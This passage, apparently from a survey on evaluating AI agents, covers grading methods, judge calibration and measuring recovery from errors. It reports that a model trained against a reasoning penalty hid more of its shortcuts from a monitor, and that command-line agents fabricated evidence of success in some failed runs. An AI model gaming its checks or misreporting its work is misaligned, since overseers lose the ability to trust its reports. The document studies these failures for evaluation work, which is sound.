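Hudson built a more elaborate weight by multiplying three factors, each scaled from 0 to 1: how widely the top ten recent models' scores are spread, what share of recent models have a score, and how new those models are. A benchmark with values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 gets a weight of 0.054. This weight is reasonable for ranking models, but only the share of models with a score is useful for weighting coverage. If every recent model passed a test of identity checks, the spread and the weight would both be zero, even though the test would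 still cover identity checks.

Hudson also counts a benchmark in full under every activity it belongs to. With 1,750 assignments for 452 benchmarks, each benchmark is counted almost four times on average. This doesn't distort the count for any single activity, but adding up the activities would count the same evidence repeatedly.

A survey's arithmetic is worth checking before publication. Most of the figures that Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues give for individual benchmarks are multiples of 1/41, as expected with 41 activities. But three figures (44.4%, 33.3% and 22.2%) are multiples of 1/9, and the middle level of the same classification has nine categories, so the table may mix two denominators.

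### Why a family's best member overstates coverage

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that rating each family by its best member gives an "optimistic upper bound". The overstatement grows with the size of the family. Suppose each benchmark independently has a 10% chance of scoring recovery. The chance that a family of m benchmarks contains at least one that does is 1 − 0.9^m:

- For a family of two, it is 19%.
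- For a family of nine, it is 61%.

Their benchmark families ranged from two to nine members, so a large family could look much better covered than a small one even if its individual benchmarks were no better. A benchmark that belongs to two families can also improve the ratings of both. For example, MAST, a study of failures in teams of agents, is in both their trace-debugging and multi-agent families, and it provides the only top rating in the trace-debugging family.

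The best member's rating shows whether anyone has built a test of the behaviour. To show how well the family covers it, a table should give the number of members that test it, such as "1 of 9". Similarly, one confirmation task among 100 isn't enough to say that a suite covers confirmation.

### How far a count generalises

If the airline codes every part of its own suite, its counts have no sampling error, and the main uncertainty is whether the codes are right. Sampling error arises when someone uses a few benchmarks to describe a larger population. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate it, and works better for small samples than the usual "plus or minus" formula. For a share p among n benchmarks, the 95% interval is

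[p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri found strong trajectory coverage in 3 of the 15 benchmarks they audited (20%, with an interval of about 7% to 45%). Chen and colleagues classed 15 of 64 benchmarks as process-diagnostic (23%, with an interval of about 15% to 35%). A count of zero is also uncertain. If none of 20 benchmarks scores recovery, the interval runs from 0% to about 16%.

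These intervals are valid only if the benchmarks are a random sample of the population. A surveyor who picks benchmarks to illustrate different axes will find more variety than a random sample would contain, and adding more hand-picked benchmarks will narrow the interval without removing that error. A survey of hand-picked benchmarks should therefore report the count without an interval, name the benchmarks, and give the reason for choosing each one.

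### What automated tools can see

Reading tens of thousands of tasks by hand is impractical, but two recent tools can speed up the search. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search engine for about 70,000 test items from more than 20 benchmark suites. The user describes a use case in ordinary language. A language model then writes three sample test questions for it, the engine finds the items closest in meaning, and a second model call removes clearly off-topic results.

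The tool is good at revealing uneven coverage of subjects. When Diddee and colleagues searched for tasks that involve writing a function in Python, an LLM judge rated 87% of the results relevant, compared with 10% for Go. A company that writes its software in Go would learn that a general coding score is a poor guide to performance on its own work.

Its results are less reliable for specific uses. The LLM judge rated 89% of the top 20 results at least partly relevant for broad topics, but only 56% for practical applications such as studying for an exam. Ten practitioners also rated a sample of results, and their agreement was low, with kappas from 0.10 to 0.29. They mostly disagreed about whether an item was fully or partly relevant, so the tool is still useful for finding candidates but less suitable for exact percentages.

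Items on the same subject can also measure different things. Some models ranked near the top on a multiple-choice test about Hinduism but near the bottom on sentence-completion items about the same religion. Diddee and colleagues attribute such reversals partly to differences in format and scoring.

Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, measure coverage from inside a model. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of features. Each feature ideally corresponds to one concept, such as "regulatory compliance", and carries a short automatic description. To measure how well benchmark b covers concept c, they proceed as follows:

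1. They run each test item's text through the model and average the feature's activity over the words and word fragments in the text.
2. They add up these averages over all the items in the benchmark, which gives a total A(b, c).
3. They divide this total by the average total for all K features in the dictionary:

coverage(b, c) = A(b, c) / [(1/K) · Σ_c′ A(b, c′)]

A value of 1 means the concept is as active as the benchmark's average concept. A suite's value for a concept is the average over its benchmarks, and the concept counts as missing if that average is close to zero.

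In ten benchmarks analysed with a small Llama model, 314 concepts were missing, about 1% of the total. One was described as "The assistant explaining why it needs more information". The method reads only the test questions, and an assistant's explanation would normally appear in its reply, so this concept could be missing even if the questions regularly prompted models to ask for clarification.

Bohacek and colleagues also caution that the method can't find concepts that the model doesn't represent. They repeatedly left out a random fifth of the items, and the results were stable. Analyses based on two models gave similar broad themes, but the individual concepts didn't match one to one.

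Both tools examine only test inputs, so neither can show whether a grader scores a behaviour. A search for "asks before cancelling a booking" might find tasks that call for this behaviour, which would help a coder choose between 0 and 1. It couldn't justify a 2, because the same task text could be paired with a grader that checks for confirmation or one that doesn't.

Even a 0 from these tools needs checking for an agent. Many of the situations that test an agent's conduct, such as a tool that fails or a second booking in the customer's profile, appear only during the run, and the opening request may not mention them. Applying the feature method to full transcripts could reveal some of these situations, but only those that came up in the run.

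A tool to help a coder choose between 1 and 2 would have to examine the grader. A language model could read the grading code and quote the lines that seem to check each axis. The coder could then confirm them by submitting a pair of runs. Neither paper tests this approach, so its error rate is unknown.

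## How to judge a trajectory and check the judge

When a survey shows that nothing in a suite scores confirmation or identity checks, the evaluator has to add a grader that does. The five common grading methods differ in how much someone must specify in advance. A reference path specifies every step, while a human reviewer may need only the task and the company's policy. Methods that specify less catch more kinds of fault, but their verdicts are harder to reproduce, so the evaluator also has to test the judge.

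### Matching a reference path

This grader compares the agent's tool calls with a recorded sequence. For the refund, the sequence could be to open the customer's profile, open the Boston booking, open the Denver booking and cancel Boston. The careful run passes, but the careless run fails on its first call, which cancels Denver.

Path matching would also fail an agent that opened the Denver booking first, even though most tasks have many valid paths. The score doesn't distinguish that harmless swap from a skipped identity check. It also leaves out what the agent writes, so an agent could make all the right tool calls, tell the customer a false refund rule and still pass. Path matching is best kept for procedures that require a specific order.

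### Checking milestones

With milestones like ToolSandbox's, the refund agent would have to open the profile and the Boston booking, in either order, and get the customer's approval before cancelling that booking. Cancelling any other booking would be a minefield, or forbidden event, so the careless run would score zero for cancelling the Denver trip, even though the agent later reinstated it.

The grader misses anything the list's writer didn't anticipate. Without the minefield, the careless run would lose credit for skipping steps but not for cancelling the wrong trip.

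### Testing rules in code

A coded rule can cover every task that involves the same kind of action. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, give each rule a guard, which determines when it applies, and an assertion, which must then hold. The airline could write three:

- When the agent cancels a booking, it must already have opened the profile that matches the customer's ID.
- When the agent cancels a booking, it must already have opened that booking's record.
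- When the agent changes a booking, it must be one that the customer asked to change.

The careful run satisfies all three rules and the careless run breaks all three. If an agent never cancels anything, the first two rules never apply, so the evaluator should record them as "not tested" instead of passed.

Code gives the same verdict every time on the same log, but it handles free text badly. The false statement about refunds breaks none of these rules. A rule that requires the customer's consent is also hard to code, because people agree in many ways and sometimes with conditions.

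Several recent instruments use code to score agents directly. In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) replay an agent's tool calls in order and check whether each one could run. The tool must exist, the arguments must fit it, its preconditions must hold, and any value the call refers to must be available. If the seventh of ten calls is the first invalid one, the run is valid for 0.6 of its length.

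They scored 6,768 runs by three models, each using four planning methods. When GPT-5.4 followed an unchecked plan on BFCL, a benchmark of multi-step tool use, it reached the right result in 94% of runs, but every call was valid in only 47%. At least half of its successful runs therefore included an invalid call. When a verifier checked the plan first, every call was valid in 94% of runs.

However, a valid call can still be forbidden. The airline's cancellation tool doesn't enforce the refund rules, so every call in the careless run would work and the run would probably get a perfect score.

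*GroundEval* tests whether an agent had the evidence for its answer. A contract lists what the agent must check, which sources it may use and the date after which information is off limits. For example, if a user asks whether anyone wrote a report after an incident and no one did, the agent must answer "no" and must also have searched the places where such a report would be. On questions like this, the search counts for 70% of the score by default and the answer for 30%.

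Two LLM judges gave one plausible response 0.85 or more, but it scored 0.000 on GroundEval because the agent had never retrieved the document its answer depended on. The software drafts each contract from a recorded run, and a person then corrects the draft and must remove anything incidental to that run.

*ProcBench* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2026; later renamed ProcCtrlBench) scores coding agents for 11 defects, such as repeated steps and overlong chains of actions. Two people labelled 200 runs, and a third settled disagreements. The detectors found repeated steps with a precision of 0.86 (the share of flags that were right) and a recall of 0.85 (the share of real cases they found). For a defect called "weak tool", the figures were only 0.55 and 0.52. All these figures may overstate the detectors' accuracy, because they appear to cover all 200 runs, including 80 that the team used to tune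 the detectors. None of the 11 defects is a missing identity check or an unauthorised change, so the careless refund might lose points only for wasted steps.

### Scoring a rubric with an LLM judge

An LLM judge can assess the agent's messages as well as its tool calls. Using a rubric for the refund, the judge could check whether everything the agent said about the rules matched the policy, and whether the customer clearly agreed to each change. The careless run fails both checks. The six gates that Cao and colleagues applied to τ-bench are such a rubric.

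*Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) presents checklists of yes/no questions for 20 research tasks. One task is to add up the points that drivers over 28 scored in one Formula 1 race. Its checklist has 12 questions, including whether the agent looked up the season's calendar and whether it identified the right race.

GPT-4.1 answered correctly and met 11 of the 12 requirements. Its weighted score was 84 out of 100 because it did the final sum itself instead of using a code tool, as the checklist required. GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 but got the answer wrong, so a good process score can't replace the outcome score. The code tool requirement also shows how a rubric can go back to requiring a reference path. Unless arithmetic without a tool is a real risk in the application, that requirement penalises a valid method.

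GPT-4.1, used as the judge, gave the same answers as people to between 94% and 99% of the questions, depending on the agent and the set of tasks. About half of the answers for one agent, o3-mini, were no, so the judge couldn't have matched people this often by always answering yes. But many of the questions are only about whether the agent used a certain tool, which is easier to judge than whether a message misled a customer.

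An LLM judge also needs the full record. In their audit of failed computer-use runs, Dong and colleagues took the screenshots away from two LLM judges, which changed 12 of the first judge's 150 verdicts and 13 of the second's. The first judge then detected 8 wrongly graded failures, down from 14, and the second detected 6, down from 10.

### Human review

A person can notice a fault that nobody listed in advance. For instance, a reviewer of the careless run might point out that the Denver booking survived only because nobody else had bought the seat.

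The main drawback of human review is the time it takes. Barke and colleagues' annotators needed 20 to 24 minutes per run, or 62.5 hours for 170 runs. People also disagree, and how much depends on the question and how well the instructions define it. Three annotators working from Barke and colleagues' definitions reached an average kappa of 0.89 on 30 runs. In Dong and colleagues' audit, two groups of reviewers reached only 0.59 when deciding whether a recorded failure was the agent's fault. Their sample included all the runs on which the LLM judges had disagreed.

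Most evaluators will need several methods. Coded rules can check every run for violations that someone has foreseen, an LLM judge can assess the messages, and people can review a sample and decide the cases that matter most.

### Datasets that test judges

Collections of labelled runs, such as the three in Mazaheri and Mazaheri's audit, test judges rather than agents. An early example is *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025). Experts reviewed 1,302 runs by web agents, drawn from five benchmarks and four models, and answered questions about success, side effects and needless repetition. Researchers can compare an LLM judge's answers with the experts'. The experts' answers also showed that the benchmarks' coded graders tended to understate how often agents succeeded.

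Later datasets are labelled in more detail. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 runs from HotpotQA, GAIA, BFCL and τ²-bench, with human labels for all 8,509 agent steps. A step gets +1 if it helps, 0 if it is neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. After an error, every step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. In the careless refund, cancelling Denver would get −1 and reinstating it would probably get +1.

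Fan and colleagues tested 20 models as judges. The best, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with reasoning turned on, labeled 81.6% of steps correctly. In 65.8% of runs, it correctly identified the first error or correctly found that there was none. The judges tended to be too generous and often mistook neutral steps for helpful ones.

The step accuracies look less impressive beside a baseline judge that approves every step. Based on the published shares of correct steps, that judge would be right on roughly 77% of steps in the BFCL runs, better than most of the 20 models. Its average accuracy over the four sources would be just under 60%.

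The share of good steps is also a poor way to rank agents. The weakest of the five agents, based on a small Qwen model, had a relatively high share because it gave up early on hard tasks and so had less time to make mistakes.

Barke and colleagues' dataset contains 170 failed runs from 11 settings. For each one, annotators marked the earliest failure from which the agent didn't recover, and assigned it one of nine causes, such as misreading a tool's output or inventing information. The judge has to name the exact step. GPT-5 did this first from the run alone, and then with a list of the rules that the run appeared to have broken:

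| Source of runs | Median steps | Judge alone | Judge with broken rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (retail service) | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Magentic-One (web and file tasks) | 33 | 32.6% | 34.1% |
| Two earlier failure datasets | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |
| Flash (cloud incidents) | 3 | 80.2% | 81.7% |

The list helped most on τ-bench, but even there the judge picked the wrong step more often than the right one. A cheaper version, which writes all its rules at once, still raised the cost from $0.05 to $0.18 a run.

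The evidence can also mislead the judge. In one run, an agent wrongly believed that it had downloaded a PDF and planned around it. The list of broken rules pointed to a safety filter that blocked the agent much later, and the judge blamed the filter instead. All 170 runs in the dataset failed, so it doesn't test whether a judge can spot a violation in a successful run.

*ATBench* (2026) does include harmless runs. The judge must decide whether a run was safe and, if not, identify the source of the risk, the type of failure and the harm. The benchmark doesn't label single steps. *AgentDoG* (2026) describes ATBench as 250 safe and 250 unsafe runs, and says a run is unsafe if anything unsafe happens at any point. The careless refund would therefore probably count as unsafe despite the repair. The runs are synthetic, and people audited them. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis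 in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) extends the method to runs in two other agent systems.

### Agreement between judges is not accuracy

*scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows why agreement among several LLM judges isn't enough to establish that their scores are right, though evaluators sometimes treat it as a sign that they are. Four LLM judges used rubrics to score runs in which agents drew conclusions from raw single-cell data. The judges' scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.90, and no pair fell below 0.87.

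The same scores correlated at only 0.29 with whether the final answer was correct. Runs that passed averaged 75.9% and runs that failed averaged 58.7%, with an AUC of 0.77. Fewer than half of the runs in the top tenth by rubric score had the right answer. Claude Opus 4.8 scored slightly higher on the rubrics in one scaffold but passed more often in another.

This doesn't prove the judges were wrong. The rubrics measure progress through the analysis, and an agent can do most of an analysis well and still reach a false conclusion. Only 11.7% of the runs passed, which also limits how high the correlation could be. Experts would have to score the same runs with the same rubrics to find out whether the judges were accurate.

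Judges can agree because they share a mistake. Two models that don't check claims against the policy will both accept a plausible one such as "Economy tickets are refundable right up to departure." Correlation also ignores differences in level, so two judges can correlate perfectly even if one scores every run 20 points higher than the other.

Dong and colleagues' audit compares people and LLM judges more directly. Its two LLM judges agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.71 over all 150 runs. On the 104 runs that people also reviewed, kappa between a human group and an LLM judge was only 0.19 to 0.32. Those runs were harder than average, but the two human groups still agreed with each other at 0.59, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the low agreement between people and models.

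### Why many flags are wrong when violations are rare

Even an accurate judge can produce many false alarms. Suppose an airline has 1,000 agent runs, and 100 of them contain a violation. The judge flags 90% of the bad runs (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of the good ones (its specificity). It will therefore flag 90 bad runs and 90 good ones, so half of its flags will be false alarms.

- It flags 90 of the 100 bad runs.
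- It also flags 90 of the 900 good runs.

The judge therefore flags 18% of all runs, and half of its flags are wrong. In general, if b is the share of bad runs, the share of flags that are right is

sensitivity × b / [sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b)].

If only 1% of runs are bad, about 8% of the flags are right. On a dataset like ATBench, where half the runs are unsafe, 90% would be right. A judge's precision can therefore be far higher on a balanced test set than in use. When violations are rare, raising specificity improves precision most. Raising it from 90% to 99% in the airline example would make 91% of the flags right.

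False alarms also make differences between agents look smaller. If a second agent breaks the rules in 5% of runs, half as often as the first, the same judge flags 14% of its runs, compared with 18% for the first. The airline might think the second agent was only slightly better.

*OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) collected 31,264 runs on BFCL tasks and labelled them for problems such as ignored errors and changes the agent made before resolving an ambiguity. Nearly all the runs passed the outcome check, but 9.3% of those that passed had such a problem. In the test set for detectors, 14.8% of runs had problems, but models without special training flagged 42% to 50% of runs. Even if these models had caught every problem, at most 35% of their flags could have been correct (14.8 / 42).

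A smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, did much better after training on the labelled runs. It flagged 18.2% of runs and found 81% of the problems, and about two-thirds of its flags were right. Some of that advantage may come from learning the quirks of the labelling process, since the same process produced the training and test labels. Two people independently labelled 300 of the test runs, and their final verdicts matched the original labels 93.3% of the time. Calling every run fine would already have matched about 85% of the labels if problems were as common in those 300 runs as in the test set.

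### Calibrating a judge on human labels

An evaluator can measure a judge's error rates before relying on it. The airline could do this for each question in its rubric:

1. **Write a question with a definite answer.** "Did the customer agree to this cancellation before the agent made it?" is better than "Was the agent careful?" The instructions should also cover likely exceptions, such as a customer who agrees to cancel one booking but not another.

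2. **Set aside separate runs for tuning and testing.** He and colleagues used 80 runs to develop their detectors, 40 to convert the detectors' scores into probabilities, and 80 for evaluation. All runs of the same task should go into the same group, or the judge's prompt may end up fitted to the test tasks.

3. **Have two people label each run without seeing the judge's verdict.** Fan and colleagues showed their annotators suggestions from three models. When a separate group labelled 100 of the runs without suggestions, it agreed with the original labels on 84% of steps, compared with 89% between the original annotators. Fan and colleagues concluded that the suggestions had caused little bias, but a drop of this kind is also what one would expect if they had swayed the annotators somewhat.

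4. **Tune the judge's prompt, then freeze it.** The judge should get the same evidence as the people, including the policy, tool results and any screenshots. If the prompt changes after the test, the evaluator needs new test runs.

5. **Calculate sensitivity and specificity separately.** Overall accuracy hides missed violations when most runs are good. Suppose the test set has 20 bad and 180 good runs, and the judge catches 18 of the bad ones and wrongly flags 18 of the good ones. Both rates are 90%, but the 95% Wilson interval for sensitivity runs from about 70% to 97%.

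6. **Correct the overall rate.** The estimated true share of bad runs is (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1). With a flag rate of 18%, that is 0.08 / 0.80, or 10%.

7. **Have people check individual flags.** The correction in step 6 applies to the rate and doesn't show which flags are wrong. People should also read a random sample of the runs that the judge cleared, because checking only the flags can't reveal missed violations.

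The corrected rate can be very uncertain. In the example, the interval for specificity runs from about 85% to 94%. Even if sensitivity is exactly 90%, the true share of bad runs could be from about 4% to 14%. Narrowing that range requires more labelled good runs.

Estimating sensitivity requires more bad runs, which may be hard to find if violations are rare. The airline could add runs with planted violations, or runs that broke a coded rule. It shouldn't take bad runs only from those the judge flagged, because then the judge would seem to miss nothing. Planted violations may also be easier to spot than natural ones, so the evaluator should report results for the two kinds separately.

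The airline should repeat the test when the judge, the policy or the agent changes. If it is comparing agents, it should measure the judge's error rates for each one, since a judge may be more lenient towards some models than others.

### When process scores become training targets

Developers can use step labels to choose among an agent's attempts at a task. Fan and colleagues tested this on a set of GAIA tasks, with eight attempts at each. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, choosing by predicted outcome alone gave the right answer 56.6% of the time, and adding step labels raised this to 64.2%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 53 tasks, which would make the gain four tasks.

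Training an agent on such scores is riskier, because the agent may learn to satisfy the judge without behaving better. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. This happened in a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

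During training, language about such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But solutions with the typical features of a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention them less.

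If the 26% increase applies to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement.

Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The result comes from one small run and doesn't show that training on every kind of process score has this effect. A coded rule can check that the agent looked up an identity before making a cancellation. The agent can't satisfy that rule just by changing its wording, as it more easily could with a judge that scores its explanations. It could still learn to open the profile and ignore its contents.

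An airline that trains its agent on process scores should therefore reserve some checks for evaluation only. It should also recalibrate its judge on runs by the trained agent, because the old sensitivity figure came from agents that hadn't learned to avoid the judge's flags.

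## How to measure recovery from errors

A trajectory judge can identify the step where an agent cancelled the wrong booking. The harm from that mistake depends on what happens next, which raises three separate questions. Recoverability is whether the goal can still be reached from the current state. Recovery is whether the agent itself returns to a workable path. The third question is whether the surrounding system, such as the scaffold or the booking database, can undo the damage.

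The answers differ in the careless refund. The Denver trip was recoverable until someone else bought the seat. The agent recovered only because the customer happened to mention Denver. The airline's system did not help. If it had held the seat for an hour after every cancellation, staff could have restored the booking even if the agent had never noticed the mistake.

### Two agents with the same success rate

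Suppose agents A and B each attempt 100 tasks, and a run fails only when the agent makes an error and doesn't recover from it.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an error | 10 | 50 |
| Runs with an error and a recovery | 0 | 40 |
| Success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Recovery rate | 0% | 80% |
| Success rate if every run contained an error | 0% | 80% |

If a share e of an agent's runs contain an error and the agent recovers in a share r of those, its success rate is 1 − e(1 − r). Many pairs of e and r give a success rate of 90%, so the outcome score can't show which agent is better at recovering from errors.

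The last row assumes that the recovery rates would stay the same, which is far from certain. A's ten errors may have been irreversible, in which case B couldn't have repaired them either. With only ten errors, the 95% Wilson interval for A's recovery rate also runs from 0% to 28%. A fair comparison would start both agents from the same damaged state.

Successful runs often contain errors. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,794 runs by command-line coding agents. Of the 610 successful runs, 71% included at least one error that the agent recovered from.

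### Replaying a run to find the decisive step

The decisive step is the first action after which the agent can no longer reach the goal. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, looked for it by replaying failed τ-bench runs. Their collection, SILENT-Bench, dates from October 2026 and concentrates on silent failures, in which the agent misses the goal without a crash or an error code. The replay works like this:

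1. Apply the reference solution to a fresh database and record the result.
2. Restore the database as it stood after each step of the failed run.
3. From each restored state, apply the rest of the reference solution and check whether it still produces the recorded result.
4. Mark the first action after which it doesn't.

If the agent in a refund run cancels the Denver trip and then gives up, the cancellation is the decisive step. Before it, cancelling the Boston trip would have produced the correct database, but afterwards, cancelling Boston would leave both trips cancelled.

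Most failures had no decisive step. In 596 failed runs by an agent based on the small model Llama-3.1-8B, replay confirmed a decisive step in only 66, or 11%. The share was 36.4% for airline tasks (56 of 154) and 2.3% for retail tasks (10 of 442). In the rest, the agent stopped while the goal was still reachable. In one run, for example, the agent looked up a customer's profile and passed the case to a human colleague without making the requested change.

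The share also depends on the agent. In a separate set of airline runs, replay confirmed a decisive step in 35% of the Llama agent's failures but in none of the 30 failures by an agent based on Mistral-24B.

Replay tries only the reference solution and doesn't search for a repair. If the airline's tools can reinstate a booking, cancelling the Denver booking can be undone, but replay would still mark it as decisive. This limitation may partly explain the much higher shares on τ²-bench, where replay found a decisive step in 63% of GPT-4.1's retail failures and 87% of its phone-support failures. An agent can often reverse a wrong phone setting, but the reference solution doesn't include that reversal.

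On SWE-bench Verified, the share of failed runs judged unrecoverable depended heavily on what counted as a repair. Naagarajan and Streif cut 198 failed coding runs at successive points, applied the reference repair and ran the project's tests. By this standard, only 7.6% of the runs ever became unrecoverable. The figure rose to 52.4% when they checked only whether the reference patch, a list of line-by-line edits, would still apply to the changed files. A patch can stop applying because the agent has rewritten a few nearby lines, which a programmer could easily work around, so the lower figure is closer to the ordinary meaning of recoverable. Neither figure is easy to reconcile with the paper's finding of a decisive step in 120 of the 198 runs.

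Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) use a more careful test in *SecondChance*. They call an error fixable only if they have carried out a fix from the restored state, and unfixable only if the environment's code rules out every fix. They label every other error "unknown" instead of guessing, which makes that group large. Of 129 errors, 57 were fixable, 15 were unfixable and 57 were unknown.

They also traced 30 runs state by state on BFCL, the benchmark of multi-step tool use. In nine, they could prove exactly when the error became unfixable, and each time it was at the mistaken action itself, so only prevention would have helped. In 14 others, the error was still fixable when the run ended.

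### Why guessing the last step looks like skill

Some benchmarks test whether a method can name the step where a run went wrong. When replay finds no decisive step, SILENT-Bench labels the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. A rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, therefore does very well:

| Failed runs | Accuracy of always naming the last step |
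|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, airline | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, airline | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, retail | 96% |

As an LLM judge, GPT-4o did worse than this rule on all three sets. It tended to choose an early step as the root cause. Much of the gap comes from different definitions of the decisive step. When Naagarajan and Streif instructed another judge, based on Mistral-24B, to count giving up as the decisive step, its accuracy on the 8B airline runs rose from 41% to 85%.

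The advantage of a fixed position disappeared on 38 failures whose decisive step replay had confirmed. The best fixed-position rule was right about 44% of the time, compared with 42.5% for random guessing. (Random guessing does so well because the runs are short.)

Naagarajan and Streif recommend subtracting the accuracy of the best fixed-position rule, such as always naming the last step, from a method's own accuracy. This correction matters for Who&When, a collection of failed runs by teams of agents. On its hand-written cases, the best method in the original paper named the right step 8.6% of the time, while always naming the last step was right 12.1% of the time. On its automatically generated cases, a later system called RAFFLES reached 51.6%, compared with 15.9% from always naming the first step, so some methods do have diagnostic skill.

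Detecting whether a run had failed was also hard. A Mistral-24B judge read 660 transcripts and called 99% of them failures, when about 90% had failed. Its failure probabilities ranked the runs no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.433. The judge saw the conversation but not the database or the task's specification, and a correct refusal can end in the same polite hand-off as an agent giving up. This test used one judge with one prompt, so it doesn't rule out that a better-equipped judge could detect failures.

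A detector based on the model's internal activity did better. It compares the activity before each step with the average from successful runs and scores a run by its most unusual step. Its AUC was 0.787, compared with 0.716 for counting steps, but fell to 0.624 on failures in which no tool had returned an error. If 5% of runs failed and the detector flagged 10% of the successful runs, only a quarter of its flags would be correct, even in a version that combined several signals.

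### When a command-line agent stops recovering

Replay needs a reference solution and an environment that can restore earlier states. Zhao and colleagues instead had annotators read 1,184 failed runs and mark the error that led to each failure, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. The median positions were step 7, about step 12 and about step 16, respectively, in runs with a median length of 27 steps.

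In one run, the agent tried to enter a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without a message, and the agent assumed it had worked. It built a whole website in the wrong folder and saw the first error at step 23, when it tried to save the work to the project. The annotators placed the point of no return at step 6, but the agent could probably have moved the files even at step 23. As Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, their "unrecoverable" means that they saw no recovery, and they didn't test whether one was possible. Their figures therefore measure whether agents recovered, not whether they could have, which is what replay measures.

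Visible signs of error were about equally common in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%). But before the point of no return, agents responded to at least one sign in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, and failed attempts took 12. Part of this contrast comes from selection, because easier errors are quicker to repair and more likely to end in success. The models date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for newer ones.

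Only 18% of failed runs ended soon after the point of no return. In another 24%, the agent mostly repaired the wrong problem, and those runs accounted for 39% of all wasted steps. In 26% of failed runs, the agent fabricated evidence of success, so an evaluator should check a repair in the environment rather than rely on the agent's report.

### Planting faults

Fault injection deliberately causes errors that the agent must recover from. The evaluator runs each task normally, runs it again with a planted failure, and compares the success rates. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to tool faults as a ratio of such rates. For the refund task, the airline could make the cancellation tool report a timeout after the cancellation has gone through. A careful agent would check the booking before trying again.

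The comparison needs a control for ordinary variation. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on every task and completes 80 of 100 in a normal run. When it repeats those 80 tasks with a planted fault, it completes 56. A second normal run would also fail on about 16 of the 80, so the fault didn't cause all 24 failures. The 56 should therefore be compared with the 64 successes expected from a second normal run.

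Existing benchmarks introduce different kinds of faults. According to Dokme and colleagues, UndoBench withholds confirmation of a call that changed something, Hell or High Water makes functions fail, and CRITICTOOL inserts tool errors into recorded runs. A test of recovery must leave the fault's effects in place, whatever the fault. *Origami as a Real-Image Benchmark for Procedural State-Transition Reasoning* (2026) calls retrying from an unchanged state only a proxy for recovery.

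An agent can complete a task after an error even if it repairs its plan poorly. *ParaRecover* (2026) scores how well agents locate errors and revise their plans when they call several tools at once. Every model's plans eventually completed more than 89% of the tasks, but average scores for the repair process were below 70. Models were better at finding the error than at writing an efficient new plan.

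### Following a run on a map of states

A state graph represents an application's screens or states as nodes and the actions that lead from one to another as edges. In *How GUI Agents Fail*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) built state graphs for ten mobile apps. Their benchmark, GraceBench, marks the valid routes for each of 169 tasks, so an agent can take any of them without penalty. A model compares video of each run with the graph and labels every step, and people checked a 10% sample of the labels.

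Suppose a ten-step run leaves the valid routes at step 2, returns at step 4, leaves again at step 9 and never returns. GraceBench would calculate:

- **Deviation rate:** Steps 2, 3, 9 and 10 are off the route, so the rate is 4/10.
- **Recovery success rate:** The agent returned from one of two deviations, so the rate is 1/2.
- **Recovery latency:** The successful return took 4 − 2 = 2 steps.
- **Recovery ability:** Each return counts as 1 divided by its latency and each failure to return counts as 0. The average is (1/2 + 0) / 2 = 0.25.

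Across 3,718 runs by 11 models, 51% of the successful runs contained a deviation or a loop of repeated actions. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate, 64%, and the lowest recovery ability. With detailed instructions, it returned from 56% of its deviations. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a much smaller model that succeeded on 17% of tasks, returned from 82%.

This doesn't show that the small model is better at recovery. It was off the route in 33% of its steps, compared with 12% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and many of its extra mistakes may have been reversible with a single tap. Zhang and colleagues warn that recovery ability depends on which errors an agent makes. When they randomly split the tasks in half, the models' rankings on the two halves were almost identical for deviation rate (an average correlation of 0.95) but less consistent for recovery ability (0.60).

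An agent that returns to a valid route often still fails the task. In 1,301 runs, the agent returned from every deviation that took it off the route, but only 31% of those runs succeeded. GraceBench also excludes payments, orders and other risky operations, so its recovery figures don't cover the mistakes an airline would worry about most.

### Do planted faults predict recovery from an agent's own errors?

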